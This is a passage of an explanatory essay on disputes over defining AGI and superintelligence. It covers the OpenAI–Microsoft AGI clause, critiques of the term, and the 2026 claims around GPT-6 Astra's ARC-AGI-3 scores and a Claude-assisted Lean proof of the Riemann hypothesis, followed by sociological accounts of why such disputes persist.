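| DeepMind, 2023 | Perhaps "expert" or better, if most tasks fit into one session |
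| Burnell and colleagues | A significant weakness in memory, unless built-in notes make up for it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90 per cent, and not AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | AGI only if it can do most paid work without remembering yesterday |

### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and much more later. In return it got a licence to use OpenAI's technology. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. This exclusion was supposed to keep such a powerful system under the control of a non-profit. It also gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim.

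In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this threshold, citing TechCrunch, and reject it as a definition because a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. The threshold could also exclude highly capable systems. A system that cured most cancers would not have counted if OpenAI had given it away, and a price war with Google could have delayed OpenAI from meeting the threshold by years.

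The profit threshold was a poor definition of general intelligence, but it was a fairly sensible way for two companies to avoid a lawsuit over whether AGI had been achieved. A contract needs a test that outsiders can apply, and profit is easier to check than intelligence.

The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to confirm it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but OpenAI would stop owing Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed the declaration. The panel would have needed a definition of AGI, and its members might well have disagreed about system A.

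In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far the technology had advanced. When OpenAI said five months later that AGI might have arrived, reaching AGI no longer affected what it owed Microsoft. That removes one motive for the announcement, though others remain, such as attracting investors.

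### Whether to keep the word

With so many definitions, some people would rather do without the term. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a careful version of the case. The authors include Margaret Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, both of whom had criticised the pause letter. They object to AGI as the goal of the whole field more than to the word, and describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

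- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- **Supercharging bad science.** A vague goal makes it hard to say what result would count as failure.
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Any definition of intelligence favours some abilities over others, and researchers present that choice as purely technical. They give Legg and Hutter's formula as an example.
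- **Goal lottery.** Researchers adopt goals because of money or luck. OpenAI's emphasis on economic value is one case, and the race for high scores on benchmarks is another.
- **Generality debt.** Developers promise a system that can do anything and put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalised exclusion.** A single grand goal shuts out people and disciplines with other ideas about what is worth building.

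The fifth trap resembles Gebru and Torres's argument that nobody can thoroughly test a system that has no stated purpose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also list eight things that researchers have meant by "general", including coping with many kinds of task, being trainable for any task and handling data unlike anything seen in training. A system could do well on one of these and badly on another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think disagreement over a concept can be productive, as it has been for decades with privacy and fairness. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals and to state openly the values behind them.

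Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar conclusion about the term "AGI". She advises people to name the event they expect, which would have prevented many of the misunderstandings over surveys and timelines.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, defended vague targets in June 2026 by comparing AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. Nobody can say exactly where the Bay Area begins, but someone driving there from far away still knows which way to go. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a term without a sharp definition is meaningless. A researcher aiming for AGI in 2005 knew to work on something broader than chess programs, whether or not the finished system would have to remember yesterday's conversation.

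The comparison works only if progress towards one definition of AGI is roughly progress towards the others. The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggest that it mostly was, since seven of the ten domains improved between the two models. But the score for memory storage stayed at zero, and the scores for memory retrieval and speed didn't improve either, so a company can make a lot of progress towards one definition without getting any closer to another. Defining AGI as a profit of $100 billion might require a different kind of progress altogether.

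A driver also needs more detail near the end of the trip. "The Bay Area" is a specific enough destination when leaving Chicago, but it doesn't help at a junction where one road goes to Oakland and the other to San Jose. Irving's comparison therefore supports Toner's advice for anyone who thinks AGI is close, while people who think it is decades away lose less by keeping the vague word.

Hendrycks and colleagues keep the term "AGI" but also list other kinds of AI, some of which they say could come before it. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a new virus capable of causing a pandemic, "recursive AI" could build much better AI without human help, and "replacement AI" could do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. A government worried about engineered viruses can test for pandemic AI now, regardless of whether the system can remember last week's conversation.

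## The claims of 2026 that AGI or superintelligence has arrived

In 2026 people applied the contested terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" to existing AI systems. In February, four academics said that language models already had general intelligence. In September, the president of OpenAI and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said much the same about one new model, and in November Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived.

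Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already argued in December 2025 over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said in a podcast interview that it doesn't, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that no finite system can be good at everything, but he thought that brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

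LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary, and he defended his use of the word with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, an eye can send 2^1,000,000 different signals, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those signals into two groups. A brain with about 10¹⁴ connections can learn only a vanishingly small share of them. But Hassabis had already accepted that finite systems must specialise, and nearly all of these ways of sorting are random and of no use to anyone.

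Chalmers's subscripts separate the two claims. A general₁ system could learn anything computable with unlimited time, memory and data, and a general₂ system is good at every possible problem within practical limits. Hassabis said brains are general₁, and LeCun denied that they are general₂, so both could be right. They still disagree about whether language models can lead to human-level ability, but they can argue about that without the word "general".

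### The exchange in Nature

The four academics were Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego. Their comment article in Nature started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to an article by Erika Johnson for their university, they think a system can meet this definition without being perfect or mastering every subject, since no person is perfect or masters every subject. They also don't think it has to work like a human brain or surpass people.

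Chen and his colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They said the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

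They also answered several objections, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes some of the answers. They argued that intelligence does not require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They argued that it does not require goals of its own either, since an oracle could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. They answered the objection that language models need far more examples than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one year.

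The chess example works if we only want to know how well somebody plays today. It doesn't help an employer who wants to know how quickly a new clerk will learn the job, which is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence.

Philosophers commenting under the Daily Nous post found other problems. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and his colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismissed bodily control as a human-centred requirement. Limiting the definition to tasks that people can do with words and pictures would fix this, but it would also narrow their claim.

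Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. His example was an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, since even an alphabet of only 30 symbols allows more than 10¹⁴⁷ possible messages of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin knew this and meant the table only to show that good answers are not the same as intelligence. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but that assumes they are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

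Gary Marcus and two colleagues, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, published a short reply in Nature and a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accused Chen and his colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. According to them, the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and others later redefined it as high test scores or as economically useful work.

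The history of the term doesn't fit this account very well. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people at work. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues also complain that people judge AI by its behaviour, yet they cite Legg and Hutter's formula in support. That formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, not how it earns them.

Their evidence about reliability is stronger. In one experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. This matters to anyone considering giving work to a model, whether or not the model is AGI.

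Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about what the models can do, because firms might take many years to reorganise around even a very capable system.

Each side also had an explanation for why the other was wrong. Chen and his colleagues thought fear of social upheaval leads some people to deny that machines are intelligent, and they borrowed Turing's phrase "heads in the sand" for this reaction. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues noted that looser definitions of AGI had spread as commercial incentives grew.

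The two groups agree that models do very well on many tests, make things up, and work differently from brains. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises details of the argument by Chen and his colleagues, but concludes that the bigger problem is the question they asked. If both sides dropped the term "general intelligence", they could still disagree about how much a slight change to a familiar task hurts models' performance, and whether it hurts people's as much. A researcher could test this by giving doctors and a model the same hundred cases, then removing one test result from each case and seeing whose diagnoses suffer more.

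### The "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. "Welcome to the AGI era," its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He said people might one day look back and decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

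Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less guarded, writing on X three days after the launch that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) reported that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which had built a data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, and had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang also wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. If he was right, Astra can't have brought about AGI in September. Fortune (2026) discussed his March claim alongside DeepMind's framework of ten mental faculties, released at about the same time. Huang did not use that framework or any other in September.

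Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He was right that Huang had given no definition, but there was some evidence, and much of the argument was about a single test.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that test how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize, which runs the test, also measured 62.7 per cent. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from the same model running in different harnesses, the software around the model.

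A language model retains nothing between requests, so after each move in a game, the harness has to send it any earlier information it needs. ARC Prize's Standard harness sends back the notes that Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, and also preserves Astra's private reasoning from earlier moves. When the record gets too long, the adapter condenses it.

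Working in the Standard harness is a bit like learning a card game while forgetting everything after each turn except what is written on a slip of paper. The player may write down that red cards are dangerous but not why they thought so, and then have to work out the reason again.

Astra could also spend different amounts of effort on reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
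|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest setting, far above its best result with the Standard harness. Keeping track of what it had learned evidently helped it more than extra reasoning before each move.

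OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

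Which score to use depends on the comparison. The adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human testers remembered their earlier thoughts, while the Standard harness is fairer for comparing models, because they all get the same interface. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

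The 99.9 per cent is also more impressive than it may look, because the score depends on how few actions a player needs. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public set. ARC Prize's baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few actions, and acknowledged that Astra had overtaken them by this measure.

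Anyone who says that AI can only repeat what it saw in training now has to explain this result. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the real world doesn't. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after seeing the result. The test may not set Astra apart from its rivals, either. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

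### Astra and the definitions

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is linked to the AGI conference and a journal, compared Astra with the tests researchers had proposed for AGI. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It also warns against combining the achievements of several systems. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to check it.

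The table applies the main definitions to Astra as it was at launch. One is the "coffee test", which Scientific American describes as entering a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee.

| Definition or test | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025 | **Not tested**, though it would probably pass a short version |
| Coffee test | None, and it would need a robot body | **Not tested** |
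| Legg and Hutter's formula | Nobody can calculate the score | No verdict possible |
| ARC tests: learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9% on unfamiliar games | Met for one kind of game; other skills **not tested** |
| DeepMind's levels, 2023 | Excellent results in mathematics and programming, but no comparison with skilled adults at most tasks | At least "emerging AGI"; higher levels **not tested** |
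| DeepMind's ten faculties, 2026 | No comparison with a representative sample of adults | **Not tested** |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100 | No score at launch; GPT-5 got 57, with zero for storing memories | **Not tested**; memory is the main doubt |
| OpenAI's charter: outperform people at most economically valuable work | 72.6% at operating a computer, 59.3% on professional tasks, 41.4% at automating workflows | Not shown |
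| Chen and colleagues' definition | They thought that earlier models already qualified | Met before Astra existed |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, of which a system must do eight | Good evidence for about two | Not shown; most tasks **not tested** |

On this evidence, Astra clearly meets two of the least demanding standards, but its makers had not shown that it met their own. The three percentages in the row for OpenAI's charter are scores on sets of tasks. They don't show how a person paid to do the same work would have scored, or how much of the economy such tasks represent.

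At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on the ten tasks for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. The AGI Society says they regarded success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

| Task, shortened | Closest evidence on Astra | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | None | **Not tested** |
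| Do the same for a new novel | Finds passages in very long texts 96 to 100% of the time | **Not tested** |
| Write biographies without invented facts | Hallucination rates of 4.2% on OpenAI's own test and 51% on an independent one | Doubtful; **not tested** directly |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | ARC-AGI-3, and it finished the game *Portal* in a few hours | Good evidence |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Praise from a legal software company in OpenAI's announcement | **Not tested** independently |
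| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | 53.3% on a test of high-quality code | Not shown |
| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | None | **Not tested** |
| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | None | **Not tested** |
| Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart; the record had been 240 | Not shown |
| Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check | OpenAI used it on the Navier–Stokes proof | Good evidence from one large case |

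The two hallucination rates differ so much because the tests measure different things. OpenAI's figure also changed from 4.2 to 2 per cent and back after publication, according to The Next Web. The independent figure, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, had fallen from 92 per cent, so Astra was clearly improving but still not reliable.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which seem to require superintelligence. The point about the tasks is fair, since most people couldn't write a prizewinning book or screenplay, or make a Nobel-worthy discovery. Only seven of the tasks are within reach of ordinary skilled people, so a system has to manage at least one of these three feats to reach eight. But Marcus had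 published both tests well before Astra, so he didn't respond to Astra's passing one test by inventing another. He used the stricter one, and explaining why would have made his position clearer.

Other experts' reactions also depended on how demanding their standard for AGI was. Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is very likely right, but someone who defines AGI as the ability to do most kinds of paid work could agree with him and still call Astra AGI. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. That alone doesn't count against calling Astra AGI, because AGI only has to match people, and the relevant test is whether Astra can do everything Goertzel can.

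Nobody seriously disputes either of Astra's ARC scores, and the president of ARC Prize praised the model in OpenAI's announcement. Apart from whether Astra is AGI, the biggest disagreement is about whether it can learn on the job. OpenAI describes an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes during long programming tasks and search its earlier work. Ana would count such notes as learning, but Hendrycks and his co-authors would not.

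A three-month trial of the model in an accounts office would settle much of this, but OpenAI published no such trial. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50 per cent chance that some model would score at least 95 on their definition by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function:

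ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum has a finite value when *s* is a complex number whose real part is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of *s*. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that at every other zero, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing.

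Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code rather than as an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement that they had "full confidence" in it.

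A Lean proof can still mislead people. Rute (2025) had listed some of the dangers in an online discussion among Lean users almost a year earlier, and the checkers dealt with each of them:

- **The proof may be of a different statement.** Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described this formal statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude.
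- **The author may have added an assumption.** The main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
- **The checking program may have a bug.** Several independently written programs accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect one.
- **The files may contain code that tricks the checker.** The communities ran checks on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any code.

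*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported that some additional checks were still running on 22 November, but that the completed ones had found no errors. The Riemann hypothesis has therefore almost certainly been proved. The certified result also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family, but not the wider families for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

The check doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two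 years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules were "drawn up in a pre-AI era".

A valid proof also can't show how much of the work Claude did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he found a promising combination of ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude towards the right way to extend it. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him and suggested steps he thought would astonish other mathematicians. So a leading expert chose the direction and an unreleased model did much of the hardest work, but the proof doesn't show what Claude would have done without direction.

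Almost nobody had expected this so soon. Days earlier, the central forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) recalls that in 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might try to solve the problem. According to Mowshowitz, Claude itself had put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 per cent and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

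### Musk, LeCun and the driverless car

Musk responded to the proof by saying superintelligence had arrived and welcoming everyone to the singularity. LeCun replied that AI still can't manage level 5 driving, which means driving without help anywhere a person could. He said most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Musk has billions of hours of recorded driving to train on. He added that robots can't do things an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV (2026) quotes his conclusion that this would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

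Other users objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. The first objection has some merit, because a learner driver already knows how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do. But a 17-year-old hasn't seen billions of hours of driving, so LeCun's point about learning efficiently still holds. The taxis show that machines can drive well in places the taxi companies have prepared for, but they don't meet the level 5 standard, which requires driving on any road and in any conditions a person could handle.

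LeCun was right about the word "superintelligence", because one proof can't establish it, even a proof this important. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages that attempts to prove the hypothesis without AI. By his own account, it has problems and is far from ready. But if it turns out to be right, Claude will have done something a person could also do.

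The proof is just as important even if critics are right about the word. Unlike Deep Blue, versions of Claude also write programs and discuss almost any subject. A system that could do most scientific research but couldn't drive a car would still change the world. LeCun's examples of cars and robots are good evidence against Musk's claim, but they do little to reassure people who fear what AI could do from inside a data centre.

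Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis had been named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who published a detailed log of the checks on the proof, had said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI able to prove the hypothesis. Since they and others chose this sign before AI reached it, critics can't fairly accuse them of picking it afterwards. But a sign chosen in advance can still be a bad one, as when many people wrongly thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion.

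Yudkowsky worries that the methods behind the proof might improve AI at anything people can test definitively, including AI research. Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof checker Lean can immediately flag a wrong step, but no program can do the same for a seating plan that puts two feuding relatives at one table.

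Musk and LeCun could presumably agree that the proof is correct and that no car can yet drive itself everywhere. If they avoided the word "superintelligence", they would have to say what they expect machines to do next. Musk could say by what year a robot will tidy an unfamiliar house as well as an eight-year-old would, and LeCun could say whether he would bet against that date. Yudkowsky and his critics could make similar forecasts about work that no program can check, such as running a company for a year.

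## What the disputes have in common and where they differ

The nine disputes run from Dreyfus's RAND paper of 1965 to the claims of late 2026. The table compares them.

| Dispute | Contested word | Factual disagreement | How each side explained the other's error | What evidence settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and MIT | "Intelligent" | Whether digital computers could play chess well, translate and cope with open-ended situations | Dreyfus: early success had hypnotised researchers. Papert: Dreyfus was afraid | Simon's dates were wrong, and machines passed most of Dreyfus's specific limits. Open-ended situations remain in dispute |
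| Kurzweil's singularity | "Singularity", "progress" | Whether computing would keep its pace and bring human-level AI by 2029 | Kurzweil: critics think in straight lines. Critics: he has found a religion | His hardware forecasts were partly right. The 2029 forecast is open |
| Intelligence explosion | "Intelligence", "explosion" | Whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of new ideas | Mostly by naming a false premise. Chalmers: some sceptics ignored the premises | Very little. The estimates of 2026 are loose |
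| AGI as a research goal | "AGI" | Whether anyone could usefully work on it yet | Researchers: enthusiasts were cranks. Altman: sceptics were mediocre | Broad systems arrived, mostly through narrow projects |
| Expert surveys | "Expert", "human-level" | When machines will match people, and how dangerous they will be | Etzioni: the worried weren't the real experts. Dafoe and Russell: he asked the wrong question | Many researchers do see a serious risk. Whether they are right is open |
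| Open letters of 2023 | "Risk", "harm" | Whether people could lose control of AI, and whether saying so distracts from present harm | Ethicists: ideology and marketing. Safety advocates: critics ignore where AI is going | Headlines about extinction didn't reduce concern about present harm in short experiments |
| AI 2027 and normal technology | "Normal", "AGI" | Whether AI can learn to do research without long use in the outside world | Few accusations. Each questioned the other's assumptions about bottlenecks | Progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario. The main question is open |
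| Definitions of AGI | "Intelligence", "AGI" | Whether progress on one ability brings progress on the others | Each: the rivals measure the wrong thing. Critics: companies choose definitions that pay | Flaws in particular tests, but not which definition to use |
| Claims of 2026 | "AGI", "superintelligence" | Whether current models can learn a job and cope with unfamiliar work | Chen and colleagues: deniers fear upheaval. Marcus and colleagues: money loosened the definition | The test scores and the Riemann proof, but not the labels |

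Most of the claims that evidence settled included a number, a date or a test. The disputes over the intelligence explosion and AI 2027 contain the fewest attacks on people's motives, which made it easier to see what the two sides disagreed about. They are still among the least settled, because the events that would decide them haven't happened.

### Words that describe and praise

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some disputes never end because of the kind of term they are about, such as "art", "democracy" or "a Christian life". Each term both describes something and praises it, so people who define it differently are also disagreeing about what deserves the praise.

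Gallie imagined a game like skittles in which nobody keeps score and "the champions" are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each team's supporters call it the champions, and each can point to real merits in its play. He held that such a dispute can't be resolved by argument, although it is "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence."

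Someone could suggest ending the dispute by calling one team the fast-bowling champions and another the straight-bowling champions. This is the same move as Chalmers's subscript gambit, which came 55 years later. Gallie accepted that it would sometimes be right, because people do confuse two concepts that share a name. He thought a dispute was more than a confusion if it met two conditions. All the teams must have learned the game from the same original example, which they all accept as the correct way to play, and it must be plausible that competing for the title makes them play better.

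"AGI" meets Gallie's other five conditions fairly well. Calling a system AGI credits its makers with an achievement, even if the speaker dreads it. The achievement has many parts, people rank those parts differently, and nobody can predict which new ability will seem important. People who use the term know that others use it differently.

It is less clear that they share an original. The obvious candidate is the human mind, which Hendrycks and colleagues took as their model, but Legg and Hutter wanted a measure for any possible agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Gallie's idea to AGI and leaves this question open. It still predicts that better AI won't be enough to end the disagreement, and the reaction to Astra supports that prediction. Competition among definitions has probably been useful too, since it has led researchers to test abilities that others had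 neglected, such as long-term memory.

Gallie's explanation therefore fits the arguments over definitions and over the claims of 2026. It doesn't fit the arguments over whether returns to AI research diminish or how much computing $1,000 will buy, because nobody in those arguments is competing for praise. People can sometimes stop arguing even about "AGI" when nothing depends on the word. OpenAI and Microsoft removed one reason to argue about it by making their payments independent of technical progress.

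### Keeping rivals outside science

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists persuade the public that their rivals aren't scientists. He called this boundary-work and said scientists use it to take over another profession's territory, keep authority and jobs from rivals, and avoid blame or outside control.

To win support for science, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall described it as practical and based on observed facts when he compared it with religion. When he compared it with engineering, he described it as theoretical and worth having as culture, whatever its uses.

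In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists used boundary-work against George Combe, who claimed that the bumps on a person's skull revealed their character. They said only trained experts could judge such claims, while Combe told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. He failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science wouldn't let him form a section for phrenology. Other scientists later took up some phrenological ideas without accepting the phrenologists.

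Most researchers similarly avoided the early AGI community, and some of them later adopted its goal. Boundary-work also describes Dreyfus's comparison of AI with alchemy, the list of pseudosciences that included the singularity, and Etzioni's appeal to "the people who should really know". But identifying boundary-work doesn't settle who was right, since the anatomists engaged in it and were right about the bumps on the skull.

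It fits less well after AGI gained rich backers, because a company with billions of dollars can pursue AGI whether or not professors call it science. It hardly fits the exchange over AI 2027, since the two groups treated each other as competent and signed an essay together.

### Forecasts that attract money and allies

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of forecasts as well as their accuracy. A forecast can attract money, recruits and political support, which may help to make it true. For example, Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* for MIT Technology Review, reports that a senior executive at an AI company said AGI always needs to be six months to a year away. The executive explained that if it were further off, the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were almost here, there would be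 no point in joining.

In his study of "deep hype", Belsunces Gonçalves explains why promises about AGI may last longer than others. Ordinary hype creates a short rush to invest and often ends in disappointment. Deep hype rests on promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so its supporters can keep waiting. He also contrasts vague technologies with narrowly defined ones such as insulin. A drug for one disease is hard to salvage if it fails to treat that disease, but the backers of a general technology can find another purpose for it.

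Other critics focus on who makes the promises. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises an essay by James O'Sullivan of University College Cork, who says the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding supports this, though it doesn't show that the warnings were meant to have that effect.

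If early dates were mainly a way to raise money, people who don't sell AI should give later ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median date was 2047, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Several company heads expect it much sooner, but so do three contributors to AI 2027, who don't sell AI either and gave even odds of strong AGI by dates ranging from 2030 to 2035. The superforecasters and the AI 2027 contributors used different definitions, so the comparison is rough.

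This explanation fits the companies' adoption of AGI and many of the claims of 2026. It fits the intelligence explosion less well, because Good proposed the idea decades before anyone could invest in it. Also, not all the promises were hard to check, since Kurzweil and the AI 2027 group published dates.

### Honest uncertainty

People can also disagree for years because the evidence is weak and they started from different opinions. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will take over most AI research within ten years, and Ben thinks the chance is 1 per cent. They then see a result that is three times as likely if this is going to happen as if it isn't. Each should multiply their odds by three, which raises Ana's estimate to 75 per cent and Ben's to about 3 per cent.

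| Independent results seen | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 1 | 75% | 3% | 72 |
| 3 | 96% | 21% | 75 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 71% | 29 |

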